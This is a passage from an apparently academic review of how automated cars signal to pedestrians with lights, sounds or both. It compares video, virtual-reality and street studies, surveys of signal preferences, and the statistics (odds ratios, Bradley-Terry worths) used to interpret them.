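In every setting, including video, people misread the two ambiguous approaches far more often than the two clear ones. But the error rates on video did not match those with a real car. When the car slowed and then passed, people misread the real car more than twice as often as the filmed one.

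Willingness to cross also differed. When the car braked early, participants in the real encounter recognised that it was stopping and said they would cross in 52% of their answers. The figure was 62% in virtual reality, 67% for the film of the real car and 85% for the film of the virtual car. The same group watched both films, so the gap of 18 percentage points suggests that it matters whether a film shows a real or a virtual car.

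The clearest difference was in when people decided. Only 1 of 154 correct answers came after the real car had stopped or passed, compared with 52 of 113 (46%) for the film of the real car and 22 of 110 (20%) in virtual reality. Fuest and colleagues infer that people find it harder to read a car's movement in virtual reality, and harder still on video. People watching a screen also lose nothing by waiting. If motion cues really are weaker on video, viewers will rely more on a light or a bell, and video studies will tend to exaggerate how much these signals help.

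The task affected the results at least as much as the medium. The virtual reality group also saw the same approaches with instructions to walk across instead of pressing a button. When the car braked early, they typically pressed the button after 4.5 seconds but started walking only after 7.2. With the extra time, errors fell from 30% to 3% when the car braked late, and from 41% to 5% when it slowed and then passed. A quick judgement about intention is therefore a poor guide to how often people would walk in front of a car.

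The comparison has weaknesses. Participants in the real encounter had an average age of 41, compared with 27 in virtual reality and 31 for the videos. The surroundings differed, and the driver couldn't repeat an approach exactly. The virtual reality and the videos had no sound, not even engine noise. Fuest and colleagues compared most of the results without statistical tests. They conclude that studies using different settings are comparable only to a limited extent.

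Later papers have cited this work more favourably. Dey and colleagues report that a film of a real car can reproduce the rate of dangerous crossing decisions to within 1%, and they treat this as support for their own video method. The figure is correct, but it comes from a single approach, in which the car slowed and then passed. In 14 of 62 answers about the real car (22.6%), people misread its intention and said yes to crossing, compared with 9 of 41 for the film (22.0%). These rates are close because two large differences cancel out. People misread the real car much more often, but only 14 of the 44 misreadings came with a yes to crossing, against 9 of 13 for the film. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) cites a comparison of the same three methods, evidently this one, as showing "only minor descriptive differences", even though this comparison found a gap between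 77% and 30%.

Dey and colleagues cite two other findings that support their case better. People estimate a car's time of arrival similarly on video and in real life, and a video test of young pedestrians' crossing safety was found to be valid and reliable. Both findings are about how people judge moving cars, so they don't show that video is a fair way to test a bell.

### Later tests

Hoggenmueller and colleagues showed 42 people the same light signal in 360-degree film viewed in a headset, computer-generated virtual reality and ordinary video. Each participant rated one version before seeing the other two. The 360-degree film gave people a stronger sense of being there, but ratings of trust and user experience did not differ significantly between versions. Because the 42 participants were split between three versions, the study could have missed real differences in those ratings. Interviews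 showed that people also paid attention to different things in each version, including the space around them and how realistically the vehicle behaved. The participants were waiting for a ride rather than deciding whether to cross, and nobody met the vehicle on a street.

Martín Serrano and colleagues had 18 participants meet a braking car at a real crossing in Spain and at a virtual copy of it, with and without a light that turned from red to green when the car was yielding. People were more cautious in virtual reality. In Fuest and colleagues' experiment, the virtual reality group was more willing to cross than the people who met the real car. The tasks differed, since one group walked and the other answered questions, and half of the Spanish participants had never worn a headset before. But because the two results differ in direction, researchers can't apply a standard correction to turn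 virtual results into real ones. Neither of these later experiments compared video with the street.

### Why nobody has pooled the results

Rouchitsas and Alm found that the evidence for external signals depended on how researchers had tested them. All seven virtual reality experiments supported the signals, the monitor experiments were mostly favourable, and those with physical prototypes were inconclusive. In three of the 20 experiments, the signal had no effect on pedestrians' behaviour. Two of these were among the five with physical prototypes, and the third used a monitor. Only three of the monitor experiments had the baseline needed to detect an effect.

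Rouchitsas and Alm attribute the contrast partly to safety concerns in real traffic and to the less reliable measures in the street experiments, which were mainly ratings. They think the laboratory results show a real benefit. Fuest and colleagues' results suggest a less favourable explanation, that signals do better in laboratories because the car's movement is harder to read there. The review can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because the experiments in each group also used different signals. A fair test would show the same car, with and without the same signal, on a street, in a headset and on a screen.

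A meta-analysis could in principle resolve such disagreements. It converts each study's result into a common measure of effect size, then averages them, giving more weight to more precise studies. Tran and colleagues considered one for their review but decided it wasn't feasible. Researchers had used the same name for measures they defined differently. "Willingness to cross", for instance, can be a yes-or-no answer after the clip or the position of a slider during it, and an average of the two would have no clear meaning. The settings also ranged from virtual reality to public roads, and many papers left out effect sizes or reported only qualitative findings.

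Tran and colleagues' decision was reasonable for such a mixed collection, though a narrower analysis might work, such as one limited to video studies that used the same crossing measure and a baseline without a signal. Even that analysis would reduce only random error. If most of the studies played a bell at a fixed volume, in a quiet room, to people already watching the car, the pooled result would share their biases.

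## Questionnaires on which signals people prefer

### Light, sound or both

Bai, Legge and colleagues (2021) made the most direct questionnaire comparison in *Investigating External Interaction Modality and Design Between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians*. They showed animated clips of an automated car at a crossing to 68 people in the United States and analysed 67 complete sets of answers. Each clip paired one of six visual options with one of five sound options. The visual options were a crossing projected onto the road, a pedestrian silhouette on the car's front, an emoji face, text on the front, text on the roof, or nothing. The sound options were a chime, a beep, a honk, a human voice or silence. Participants judged all 30 pairings in random order, which took about 45 minutes.

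Participants ranked combined signals first, visual signals second and auditory signals last, and all three differences were significant. They also rated the signals on seven-point scales for safety, comfort, trust, ease of understanding, usability and acceptance. Combined and visual signals both scored significantly higher than auditory signals on all six. Although participants preferred combined signals to visual ones, they didn't rate them significantly higher on any scale, and only the difference in comfort came close (p = 0.084). The abstract gives only the order of preference, so readers can easily miss this.

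Combined signals may still have a modest advantage on those ratings. By a rough calculation, a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations would often go undetected in a sample of 67. Bai and colleagues also pooled all the designs of each kind, so the result for combined signals includes pairings with the honk and the emoji face, which few people liked. They give no separate score for promising pairings such as the silhouette with a chime, so it is unclear whether a good light with a good sound rates higher than the same light alone.

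Each signal changed during the encounter, and the changes in sound were harder to interpret than the visual ones. The projected crossing turned from green to yellow to red, like a traffic light, but the chimes used an unfamiliar code. Slow two-tone chimes meant that people could cross, fast two-tone chimes called for caution, and fast single-tone chimes meant that they should not cross. "You would need to learn what the sounds mean," one participant wrote. Others worried about noisy streets, headphones and people with poor hearing. Sound alone would probably have done better if it had only signalled that the car was yielding.

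Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023), in *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, asked 731 people in a French online survey about three designs, all of which combined visual and auditory signals. One used light bands on the windscreen and grille, with arrows and pedestrian symbols. Another displayed a talking cartoon driver on the windscreen. The third used roadside poles with traffic lights, loudspeakers and projectors. On a six-point scale, trust averaged 3.36 for an automated car without any signal, 3.88 with the light bands, 4.00 with the cartoon driver and 4.05 with the poles. Ratings of perceived safety rose by similar amounts.

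These results suggest that people expect to trust a driverless car more if it communicates with them somehow. They can't show whether sound contributed, because nobody judged a silent version of any design. Everyone also judged the car without a signal first, so some of the increase may have come from getting used to the idea of a driverless car. A narrator described each design in its video, so participants didn't have to work out what the signals meant.

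### Which lights and which sounds

When Bai and colleagues asked people to choose one visual signal, they chose the pedestrian silhouette significantly more often than any other option except the projected crossing. Participants liked that the silhouette resembled existing symbols and didn't depend on language. One participant wrote of the emoji, "I have no idea what the smiley face means." Text was less popular than in Guo and colleagues' study, where people rated clarity instead of choosing a favourite.

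Among the sounds, people favoured the chime and the human voice. Both scored significantly higher than the honk and silence, but the chime's lead over the beep was only marginally significant (p = 0.054). Participants under 40 liked the beep more than older participants did, and older participants liked the chime more. Younger participants called the beep practical, while an older one described the chime as "Not as alarming". The paper says the two age groups had 41 and 36 people, which adds up to 77 rather than the sample size of 67. The 36 is probably a misprint for 26, since about 39% of the sample was 40 or older. Only 12% were 55 or older, so the age difference is mainly between young and middle-aged adults.

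Participants clearly preferred not to receive messages from cars on their phones. They didn't want a strange vehicle connecting to their phone, and they said the phone might be out of reach or distract them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they had not explained how the technology works. Cars would send alerts directly to nearby devices without exchanging phone numbers, and people might object less if they knew this.

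Wesseling, Mugge and colleagues (2020) compared a wider range of ideas in *Exploring Universal and Cultural Preferences for Different Concepts*. *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, Wesseling's doctoral dissertation (2025), gives the detailed results. The researchers recruited 710 adults from a consumer panel, 251 in China, 239 in Germany and 220 in the United States. Participants watched short films of seven concepts, each shown at a pedestrian crossing and in an encounter between two cars. After each film, they read an explanation and rated the concept on seven-point scales. The usability score combined four questions about clarity, intuitiveness, recognisability and performance in different conditions, and the trust score combined feeling safer and feeling comfortable.

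| Concept | Usability | Trust | Suitability for non-urgent messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display with moving icons on the car's front | 5.37 | 5.06 | 5.33 |
| Lights built into the road | 4.73 | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| Augmented reality | 4.70 | 4.36 | 4.48 |
| Assistant on a phone or in a car | 4.20 | 3.79 | 3.92 |
| Light bar in front of the windscreen | 4.12 | 3.98 | 4.19 |
| Directed sound beam | about 4.0 | 3.78 | 3.82 |
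| Suspension that exaggerates the car's tilt | 3.69 | 3.43 | 3.59 |

The sound beam uses several loudspeakers to aim sound at one place. Wesseling doesn't report its average usability score, but the other averages imply a value of about 4.0, only about 0.1 below the light bar. The light bar scored 1.25 below the display. Scores differed far more between the two visual signals than between the light bar and the sound beam, so the display's higher score doesn't show that visual signals in general are more usable than sound.

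People watching at home couldn't experience a beam of sound aimed at them. The researchers also excluded people with physical impairments or impaired colour vision, which may have removed some of those who would benefit most from sound. Wesseling suggests that lights and sound could support a display, partly to help people with impaired sight. This is a sensible argument about access, but none of the seven concepts was a combined signal, so the ratings don't show whether people would prefer one.

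Chinese participants gave higher scores than the others for almost everything. Usability averaged 5.37 in China, 4.27 in the United States and 3.50 in Germany. Chinese participants may have been more enthusiastic, or people in the three countries may use rating scales differently, so the order of the concepts within each country is more informative than the differences between countries. The display, the road lights and augmented reality scored highest for usability and trust in all three countries. The dissertation gives the German average for trust as 4.00, which is probably a misprint, because the averages for the seven concepts imply about 3.0.

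People also tend to favour visual signals when they rank general types. In *Crowdsourcing eHMI Designs* (2025), 76 people from 14 European countries ranked seven types from 1 (best) to 7. Lights and symbols tied for first with an average rank of 3.28, followed by text at 3.52, projections at 3.97, speech at 4.25, other sounds at 4.76 and human-like features at 4.90. Lights did much better here than in Wesseling's survey, perhaps because people were judging the idea of a light instead of one particular light bar. Participants in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* saw a signal that combined many features, and they preferred its visual parts to its sounds. They liked the text display most, followed by a label identifying the car as automated, a speedometer on the outside and a pedestrian silhouette.

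Some of the newest research covers alternatives to signals on the car. In *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs*, Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 124 people online about augmented reality, voice commands and gestures. In such a system, a pedestrian wearing a headset can make a request, such as asking the car to stop, and then see whether the car has accepted it. Participants preferred augmented reality cues that made the car's movement or a warning explicit. They also preferred speaking to the car in short, general commands rather than detailed ones. "Multimodal" here covers communication in both directions, so the survey doesn't show whether a light on a car should be combined with a sound.

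### How the message changes the choice

People may want light for one message and sound for another. Merat, Louw and colleagues (2018), in *What externally presented information do VRUs require*, looked for such differences among 664 people who had encountered slow driverless shuttles during public trials in La Rochelle (France), Lausanne (Switzerland) and Trikala (Greece) between November 2014 and February 2016. All respondents had ridden in a shuttle at least once, but they answered as pedestrians and cyclists sharing space with it. For each message, they could choose lights, written words, tones or spoken words (Merat, 2016, *What information do cyclists and pedestrians want*), but none of the options combined these signals.

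The table shows where respondents significantly preferred lights or sounds.

| Message | La Rochelle | Lausanne | Trikala |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle is stopping | No clear preference | Lights | Lights over spoken words |
| It is turning | Lights | Lights | Lights |
| It is about to start moving | Sounds | No clear preference | Sounds |
| It has detected me | Sounds | Lights | Sounds |

The preference for lights to show a turn is unsurprising, because cars already have indicators. In La Rochelle and Trikala, people preferred a sound to tell them that a shuttle was about to move. That message is close to a warning, and someone standing next to a stationary shuttle may not be watching it. The shuttles were also electric and nearly silent. Merat describes a focus group in which people said the lack of engine noise made the shuttle hard to locate, especially for people with impaired sight.

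The differences between cities make it hard to recommend one signal for all of them. Lausanne's trial took place on a mostly pedestrian university campus, and over half of its respondents were aged 18 to 24. Trikala's shuttle ran through the city centre. Merat and colleagues suggest that culture and the street environment explain the different answers, but they couldn't separate these from the effects of age or the different vehicles. They found no overall preference between light and sound, although people generally preferred lights and beeps to written or spoken words.

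In Wesseling's survey, sound also did comparatively well for urgent messages, but only in China, where participants rated the sound beam about as suitable for a warning in a dangerous situation as the display, the road lights and augmented reality. Germans and Americans rated the display clearly highest for this purpose. These ratings give some support to the argument that sound is better suited to warnings than to yielding messages, though they reflect participants' opinions about whether a sound would work.

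Kim and Park (2025), in *Analysis of User Acceptance and Perception for External HMIs*, surveyed 900 licensed drivers in South Korea, 300 in each of three age groups, and asked them to choose up to three useful messages for each situation. For driving behind a bus or lorry on a single-lane road, 49.7% chose advice for the following driver, such as whether it was safe to overtake. For bad weather, 52.1% chose emergency alerts. Where a road branched, 58.1% wanted traffic information, and in traffic that mixed automated and ordinary cars, 65.0% wanted to know what the automated car intended to do. Age made only a small difference.

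For a pedestrian crossing, 41.0% of respondents chose "Pedestrian Detected" as the single most useful message, compared with 24.4% for "Please Go Ahead" and 14.2% for the time left on the traffic signal. The paper reports inconsistent results for a related question that let people choose up to three types of message. "Pedestrian Detected" ranks first in the text, with 68.7%, but the car's intention, such as starting or stopping, ranks first in a table, with 69.8%. Either way, people want to know both whether the car has seen them and what it will do.

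Kim and Park tested only text. A display or a recorded voice can switch between messages such as "I have seen you" and "I am stopping", but pedestrians can't tell from a bell which one is meant unless they learn a code. A car that needs to convey several messages may therefore need words or symbols, with a simple sound at most to draw attention to them.

Participants in Wesseling's survey also rated it highly important to be told that the car had detected them. This message averaged 4.09 out of 5, just behind the message that the car was giving way, at 4.12. In their abstract, Merat and colleagues call detection the most important message, but detection, stopping, turning and starting all averaged about 3.9 out of 5 in their results. Only speed was lower, at about 3.6. People could easily mistake a detection message for permission to cross, although a car can detect a pedestrian and still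 not stop.

Wesseling asked separately whether a car should describe its own behaviour ("I brake, I see you") or advise other people ("You can cross"). Overall, 60.7% preferred a description, with similar majorities in China, Germany and the United States. This agrees with the reviews that favour description, but nearly four in ten wanted advice. The dissertation's summary says people preferred messages from the road user's point of view, which contradicts the question's wording.

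### Sounds that deter people also annoy them

The warning sound that best keeps people off the road may be one they dislike. Bazilinskyy, Merino-Martínez and colleagues (2023) at Delft University of Technology ran an online study, *Exterior sounds for electric and automated vehicles*, in which 226 participants heard but did not see a car driving past at a steady 30 km/h. Participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross, then rated how noticeable, informative and annoying the sound was.

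The researchers used 15 sounds, each with and without a recording of a quiet street, which made 30 versions. The sounds included continuous and intermittent tones at four pitches, mixtures of three tones, double beeps, a diesel engine and the noise of tyres on asphalt. Participants heard each version twice. The researchers then calculated the percentage of time that people were not holding the key, from one second into the clip until the car passed 6.2 seconds later. A higher percentage meant the sound deterred people more.

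This score averaged 44% across the 30 versions, with a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points. Louder sounds deterred people more (a correlation of 0.72 on one measure of loudness), and sounds that deterred people more were generally more annoying (0.66). Continuous high-pitched tones were particularly effective deterrents. Beeps and intermittent tones deterred people less, probably because the silent gaps gave listeners no information about the car's approach. Tyre noise was an exception to the link with annoyance, since it deterred people more than average but was the least annoying sound.

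These results come from a heavily filtered sample. A storage error erased the data of 420 of the 995 people who took part through a crowdsourcing website. The researchers excluded 370 of the remaining 575 participants, nearly all because the participants couldn't correctly type phrases they had heard, and then added 21 acquaintances. Participants chose their own volume, but each person heard every sound at the same setting, so comparisons between sounds are more trustworthy than the percentages.

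The trade-off matters when researchers use a preference survey to choose a warning. Bai and colleagues' participants liked the chime partly because it was calm and pleasant, but a warning that doesn't alarm anyone may fail. The car in the Delft study never stopped, so deterring people from crossing was always desirable. Its results therefore don't imply that a message that the car is yielding should also be annoying.

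### Why the most preferred signal may not be the best

Large samples can make the support for combined signals look stronger than it is. The surveys of 664, 710, 731 and 900 people have precise results for the questions they asked, but none compared a combined signal with the same visual signal alone. Only Bai and colleagues' study came close, with 67 unpaid participants. All of them had a driving licence, as did everyone in the Korean survey, so neither study included people whose sight is too poor to drive, who have the most to gain from sound.

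Most respondents were also imagining a situation they had never experienced. Merat and colleagues chose people who had encountered the shuttles because opinions formed before using a system don't necessarily match acceptance afterwards. Even these respondents chose types of signal from a list. Surveys of this kind probably underestimate how annoying sounds would be, because someone who hears a chime in a few clips can say whether it is pleasant, but not how it would feel to live beside a crossing where hundreds of cars chime every day.

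A combined signal also has an advantage in a questionnaire because it adds a sound to the visual signal with no drawback for the respondent. Some people may choose it for the sake of others. One of Bai and colleagues' participants called visual signals better than sound alone "but no good for blind people". If many people reasoned like this, they would rank combined signals first without rating them as clearer or safer for themselves, and the results were close to this pattern. Bai and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results better than the idea that the sound made the signal easier to understand.

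However, the same participants rejected phone alerts, which would also have given them an extra source of information. To find out whether people value sound itself or just having more signals, researchers could compare a silhouette alone, a silhouette with a light band, and a silhouette with a chime. If the light band raised preference as much as the chime, the benefit would have little to do with sound.

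In the French survey, which design people preferred depended on the question. Participants rated the talking cartoon driver significantly higher for trust than the light bands. But when they ranked the designs by how much each would increase their trust, the light bands came second and the cartoon driver last. They also liked the light bands more, rating them 6.43 out of 10 against 6.19 for the cartoon driver.

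Bonneviot and colleagues also showed a dangerous situation in which a second car overtook a stopped one while a pedestrian was crossing. All three designs flashed a danger signal, and participants rated these signals as useful, with averages of about 4.7 out of 6. They then rated whether the signal would make them want to cross. The averages ranged from 3.35 to 3.49, just below the midpoint of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, so respondents on average leaned slightly against crossing. The researchers therefore go too far in concluding that people would cross despite the warning. Some respondents may also have been thinking of the device in general rather than the danger signal. But these scores are still high for a signal meant to stop people, and the usefulness ratings did not reveal this problem.

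## Video studies that ask people to rate or choose

Bai and colleagues' participants preferred combined signals to visual ones but didn't rate them as significantly clearer or safer. In the video study *Evaluation of Common External Communication Concepts of Automated Vehicles*, Haimerl, Colley and Riener (2022) asked people whether they would cross in front of a car that signalled with a light, a sound, both or neither. In another video study, *Comparison and Evaluation of Visual and Auditory Signals*, Ahn and Lim (2022) had people choose which of two warnings would better prevent an accident. Combined signals did well in both studies, but in the first they did worse than a light alone for one group of participants, and in the second the results depended heavily on which light and sound were used.

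### A green light and a pulsing sound

Haimerl and colleagues recruited 120 people in Germany, 64 of whom had an intellectual disability. Six organisations that employ disabled people in sheltered workshops helped to find and interview those 64. People with intellectual disabilities often have less working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using, so a second signal could burden them more than it would other pedestrians.

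Each participant watched four 12-second animated clips. In every clip, an empty car drove towards the viewer at about 50 km/h and began to yield about 20 metres away. This is late, since a car has to brake hard to stop in that distance at that speed, and one participant complained about it. The car gave no signal in one clip, showed a green light on its front in another, made an electronic sound that pulsed once a second in a third, and used both the light and the sound in a fourth. The order of the clips varied between participants.

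The researchers based the light on the most common features in the 2020 taxonomy but made it green because people in earlier work had rated green best for yielding. They avoided speech because some people can't process it or don't know the language. Text would have excluded few of the 43 participants with an intellectual disability who described their reading, since 29 could read sentences and 12 could read single words. Only two could not read at all.

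After each clip, participants answered yes or no to "Would you cross the street?" They then rated the signal on a version of the short User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ-S) that Haimerl and Riener had developed with caregivers and workshop employees. Its answer scale was seven faces, ranging from red and unhappy to green and happy. Participants were told in the introduction to every clip that the car wanted to show them it would yield, so the study couldn't test whether they would understand the signal on their own.

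The table gives the average scores for practical quality, from 1 to 7.

| Group | Light | Light and sound |
|---|---|---|
| With an intellectual disability | 6.33 | 6.20 |
| Without | 5.94 | 5.98 |

Both groups gave lower practical scores to the sound alone and to the car without a signal. Both gave the combined signal the highest enjoyment score, with the light close behind. Neither the practical nor the enjoyment score differed significantly between the light and the combined signal. The two groups' practical ratings did follow significantly different patterns (p = 0.001), but that test covers all four clips, so it doesn't show that the groups disagreed about adding sound to the light.

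On the questionnaire's usual scale from −3 to +3, the scores of people with an intellectual disability would be 2.33 and 2.20, which are unusually high. The way the researchers collected the ratings probably explains some of the enthusiasm. Haimerl and colleagues acknowledge that people may be drawn to smiling faces, and that participants may have wanted to please the workshop staff who interviewed them.

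### From odds ratios to probabilities

The crossing answers appear to show much larger effects. For people without a disability, Haimerl and colleagues report an odds ratio of about 19 for the light and 75 for the combined signal, compared with no signal, and 1 for the sound alone.

Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If eight in ten people would cross, the odds are 8 to 2, or 4. An odds ratio divides the odds in one situation by the odds in another. It can be much larger than the ratio of the chances, so an odds ratio of 75 does not mean that people are 75 times as likely to cross, which is impossible if most people would cross anyway. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives a medical example in which 85% of patients survive with a drug and 70% with a placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients who take the drug are only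 1.2 times as likely to survive.

Readers can use the model's intercept, 1.45, to convert the crossing results into probabilities. The intercept is the natural logarithm of the odds that a typical participant without a disability would cross when the car gives no signal.

- **No signal:** the odds are e^1.45, or about 4.26. The probability is 4.26 ÷ 5.26, or 81%.
- **Sound:** the odds ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 81%.
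- **Light:** the odds are 4.26 × 19.46, or about 83. The probability is 83 ÷ 84, or 98.8%.
- **Light and sound:** the odds are 4.26 × 74.74, or about 318. The probability is 318 ÷ 319, or 99.7%.

The light therefore adds about 18 percentage points to the probability of crossing, and the sound adds less than one more. When a probability is near 100%, a small rise can increase the odds greatly, because odds have no upper limit. Here the sound cuts the chance of refusing to cross from 1.2% to 0.3%, which raises the odds of crossing almost fourfold.

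The odds ratios are also very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 4 to 98 for the light and 9 to 602 for the combined signal. Haimerl and colleagues write that combined signals performed better than visual ones for people without a disability, but they compared each signal only with no signal. The intervals overlap so much that the advantage over the light could easily be due to chance. With the intercept held at 1.45, the interval for sound is consistent with anything between a fall to 58% and a rise to 93%, so the study can't establish that the sound had no effect.

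### Typical and average participants

These probabilities are for a typical participant, not the share of all participants who said yes. Because everyone answered four times, the model includes a tendency to cross for each person, and the typical participant is in the middle of that range. Some people are far from the middle. One said that crossing was out of the question without eye contact with a driver. Liu, Belsher and Evatt (2016), in *Creation of Interpretable Summary Measures in Displaying Results from Mixed-effects Logit Models*, argue that odds ratios from such models are hard to interpret without averaging over these differences, and recommend reporting probabilities.

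Haimerl and colleagues don't report how many people said yes to each clip, so the averages in the table below are rough estimates. They are based on a standard deviation between participants of about 3 on the log-odds scale, a wide spread implied by the paper's figures for how much of the variation the model explains.

| Signal | Without a disability: typical participant | Without a disability: estimated average | With an intellectual disability: typical participant | With an intellectual disability: estimated average |
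|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 67% | 90.6% | 75% |
| Sound | 81.0% | 67% | 85.1% | 70% |
| Light | 98.8% | 90% | 98.8% | 90% |
| Light and sound | 99.7% | 94% | 94.6% | 80% |

The averages are further below the maximum, but adding sound to the light still makes little difference for people without a disability. Each group had 53 members after the researchers dropped 14 people who had left questions unanswered, so a rise from 90% to 94% would be about two people.

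For a participant with an intellectual disability, the calculation has two more terms. The first is the effect of disability when the car gives no signal, which is +0.82 and not significant. The second, the interaction, is the difference in a signal's effect between the groups. It is −0.53 for the sound, −0.83 for the light and −3.72 for the combined signal. The log-odds of crossing with the combined signal are therefore 1.45 + 0.82 + 4.31 − 3.72 = 2.86, where 4.31 is the logarithm of 74.74. This gives odds of about 17, or a probability of 94.6%. For the light, the sum is 1.45 + 0.82 + 2.97 − 0.83 = 4.41, which gives a probability of 98.8%.

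Among people with an intellectual disability, the combined signal thus increases willingness to cross less than the light does, but more than no signal does. In Haimerl and colleagues' chart of odds ratios, the interaction between the combined signal and intellectual disability is 0.02. Multiplying this by the combined signal's odds ratio of 75 gives about 1.8, a small increase over no signal, so the 0.02 does not mean a fiftyfold drop in willingness to cross. The same calculation gives about 8.5 for the light.

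The researchers conclude that combined signals did significantly worse than the light alone for people with an intellectual disability. The crossing model doesn't test this comparison. It shows that the combined signal's improvement over no signal was significantly smaller in this group than in the other group (p = 0.002). Based on the estimated averages, the gap between the light and the combined signal would be about five people in 53, which is large enough to take seriously but isn't conclusive.

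### Why adding the sound might have hurt

Haimerl and colleagues suggest that two simultaneous signals overloaded people with less working memory. Mayer's redundancy principle is consistent with this explanation, and Trypke, Stebner and Wirth (2023), in *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, review 63 studies of such effects. But a green light and a pulsing sound are much simpler than a lesson. Two participants who had rated the combined signal well but still refused to cross told interviewers that they found it simple and understandable but felt unsafe. That doesn't sound like overload, although neither could explain why they would cross with the light alone.

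The choice of sound explains this better. Haimerl and colleagues wanted a sound that people could hear in traffic and that "expresses danger or generates caution", but every car in the clips was giving way. The combined signal paired a green light, which many people associate with permission to go, with a sound suited to danger. Some participants heard the sound as a warning rather than as "You may cross now", and it confused them. A better loudspeaker would only have made the warning clearer, although the researchers list this confusion among the problems with participants' loudspeakers.

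Other participants heard a distorted sound, barely heard it, or heard nothing. For those who heard nothing, the combined clip was the same as the light clip, and the sound clip was the same as the clip without a signal. This may partly explain why the sound alone had an odds ratio of exactly 1 among people without a disability. It can't explain why people with an intellectual disability were less willing to cross with the combined signal than with the light alone, because a sound they couldn't hear would have made no difference.

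However, the two groups took part under different conditions. Labour attendants from the workshops led many of the interviews with disabled participants. The researchers recruited the control group through caregivers and Facebook posts, and its members presumably used their own devices. If the attendants made sure the sound was on, more people in the disabled group would have heard the apparent warning, so the difference between the groups might come partly from the equipment. Haimerl and colleagues can't check this. They also can't fully describe the two groups, because a technical fault erased the age, gender and literacy data of 38 participants.

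Later researchers have cited the study as support for combined signals. Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs*, summarise its finding as a positive effect on "quality and inclusion" and leave out the worse crossing result. The wording comes from Haimerl and colleagues' own discussion, where they say that mixed signals should be a general target. Their data fit better with what they say elsewhere in the paper, where they recommend a visual signal for people with intellectual disabilities and say that "no general recommendation can be made", because blind people need sound.

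### A warning from a parked car

Ahn and Lim tested a warning rather than a yielding message. In their scenario, a parked automated car blocks the view between a pedestrian and the driver of an approaching car, so the parked car warns the pedestrian not to step out. The researchers staged this with two real cars and filmed it from the pedestrian's position with a 360-degree camera. Thirty-six students in South Korea, aged 20 to 31, watched the films in a headset.

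The warnings used two visual and two auditory signals. A light band below the windscreen and a beep drew attention without stating a message, while a display showed the word "stop" and a recorded voice said it. Participants saw or heard eight warnings, made up of each signal alone and the four combinations of one visual and one auditory signal. Every film included a warning. Ahn and Lim filmed at night so that the display would be easy to see, which probably helped both visual signals.

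Participants watched two warnings at a time and chose the one they thought more appropriate and better at preventing an accident. The eight warnings made 28 possible pairs, too many for one session, so each participant judged seven pairs and each group of four participants covered all 28. There were nine groups, so nine people judged each pair and each warning appeared in 63 comparisons.

| Warning | Times chosen, out of 63 | Estimated worth |
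|---|---|---|
| Text and beep | 56 | 0.505 |
| Light band and beep | 45 | 0.160 |
| Text and voice | 45 | 0.160 |
| Light band and voice | 42 | 0.128 |
| Text | 20 | 0.018 |
| Beep | 19 | 0.017 |
| Light band | 15 | 0.012 |
| Voice | 10 | 0.007 |

Ahn and Lim's table puts warning number 7, the text with the beep, clearly first and number 6, the light band with the voice, last among the four combinations. Number 7 also had the highest average in both sets of ratings that participants gave afterwards. In their text, Ahn and Lim call number 6 the best design, but the "6" is almost certainly a misprint.

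### The Bradley-Terry model

The worths in the table come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning choices between pairs into a single scale. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*. The same model can rank chess players from the results of their games. It gives every player, or in this case every warning, a positive number called its worth, and assumes that:

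probability of choosing A over B = worth of A ÷ (worth of A + worth of B)

If two warnings have the same worth, the model predicts that people will choose each of them half the time. The text with the beep has a worth of 0.505 and the text alone has a worth of 0.018, so the model predicts that about 97% of people would choose the text with the beep (0.505 ÷ (0.505 + 0.018)). Only the ratios between worths matter, since doubling all of them would leave every probability unchanged.

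A computer estimates the worths by starting with a guess and adjusting it until each warning's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. For example, the text with the beep has a predicted 97% to 99% chance of winning against each of the four single signals, 76% against each of the light band with the beep and the text with the voice, and 80% against the light band with the voice. These chances add up to 6.2 wins in seven comparisons. Nine people judged each pair, so the predicted total is 9 × 6.2, or about 56, which matches the 56 times participants chose it.

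The ratio of two warnings' worths is the odds of choosing one over the other, so a large ratio can exaggerate a difference, as an odds ratio can. The text with the beep has 28 times the worth of the text alone, but participants chose it 2.8 times as often overall. The counts are easier to understand, although they depend on which alternatives each warning was compared with. In this experiment, participants compared every warning with the same alternatives equally often, so the counts and the worths give the same order.

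The 97% is a prediction rather than an observed result. Only nine people compared those two warnings directly, and Ahn and Lim don't report what they chose. The model bases its prediction on all 252 choices, 243 of which were between other pairs of warnings. This works if people judge all the warnings on roughly one scale, but less well if, for example, they compare visual signals by clarity and sounds by unpleasantness. The model also treats the choices as independent, although each participant made seven.

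Combinations clearly did better than single signals. Even the lowest-placed combination, the light band with the voice, has a predicted 88% chance of beating the highest-placed single signal, the text alone. The order among the combinations is less certain. The text with the beep has a predicted 76% chance of beating either of the next two combinations, but a rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval at about 55% to 90%.

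Participants also judged which warning looked more effective while giving it their full attention, and two signals seem like more of a warning than one. Nobody measured whether participants would have stopped, or stopped sooner.

### Unclear lights and an unpleasant voice

After making their choices, participants took off the headset and rated all eight warnings on two five-point scales. One measured how easily and clearly the warning conveyed its meaning, and the other how strongly and urgently. Average ratings differed significantly between the warnings on both scales. The text with the beep was rated slightly clearer than the text with the voice, even though the latter gave the word "stop" twice. The voice alone was rated less clear than the beep alone, although it used a word.

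Participants' comments help explain these choices. They complained most often that the meaning of the light band (18 mentions) or the beep (15) was unclear. In nine comments, participants called the text intuitive and clear. In another nine, they said the beep was familiar from existing vehicle warnings, which may be why people chose it slightly more often than the light band.

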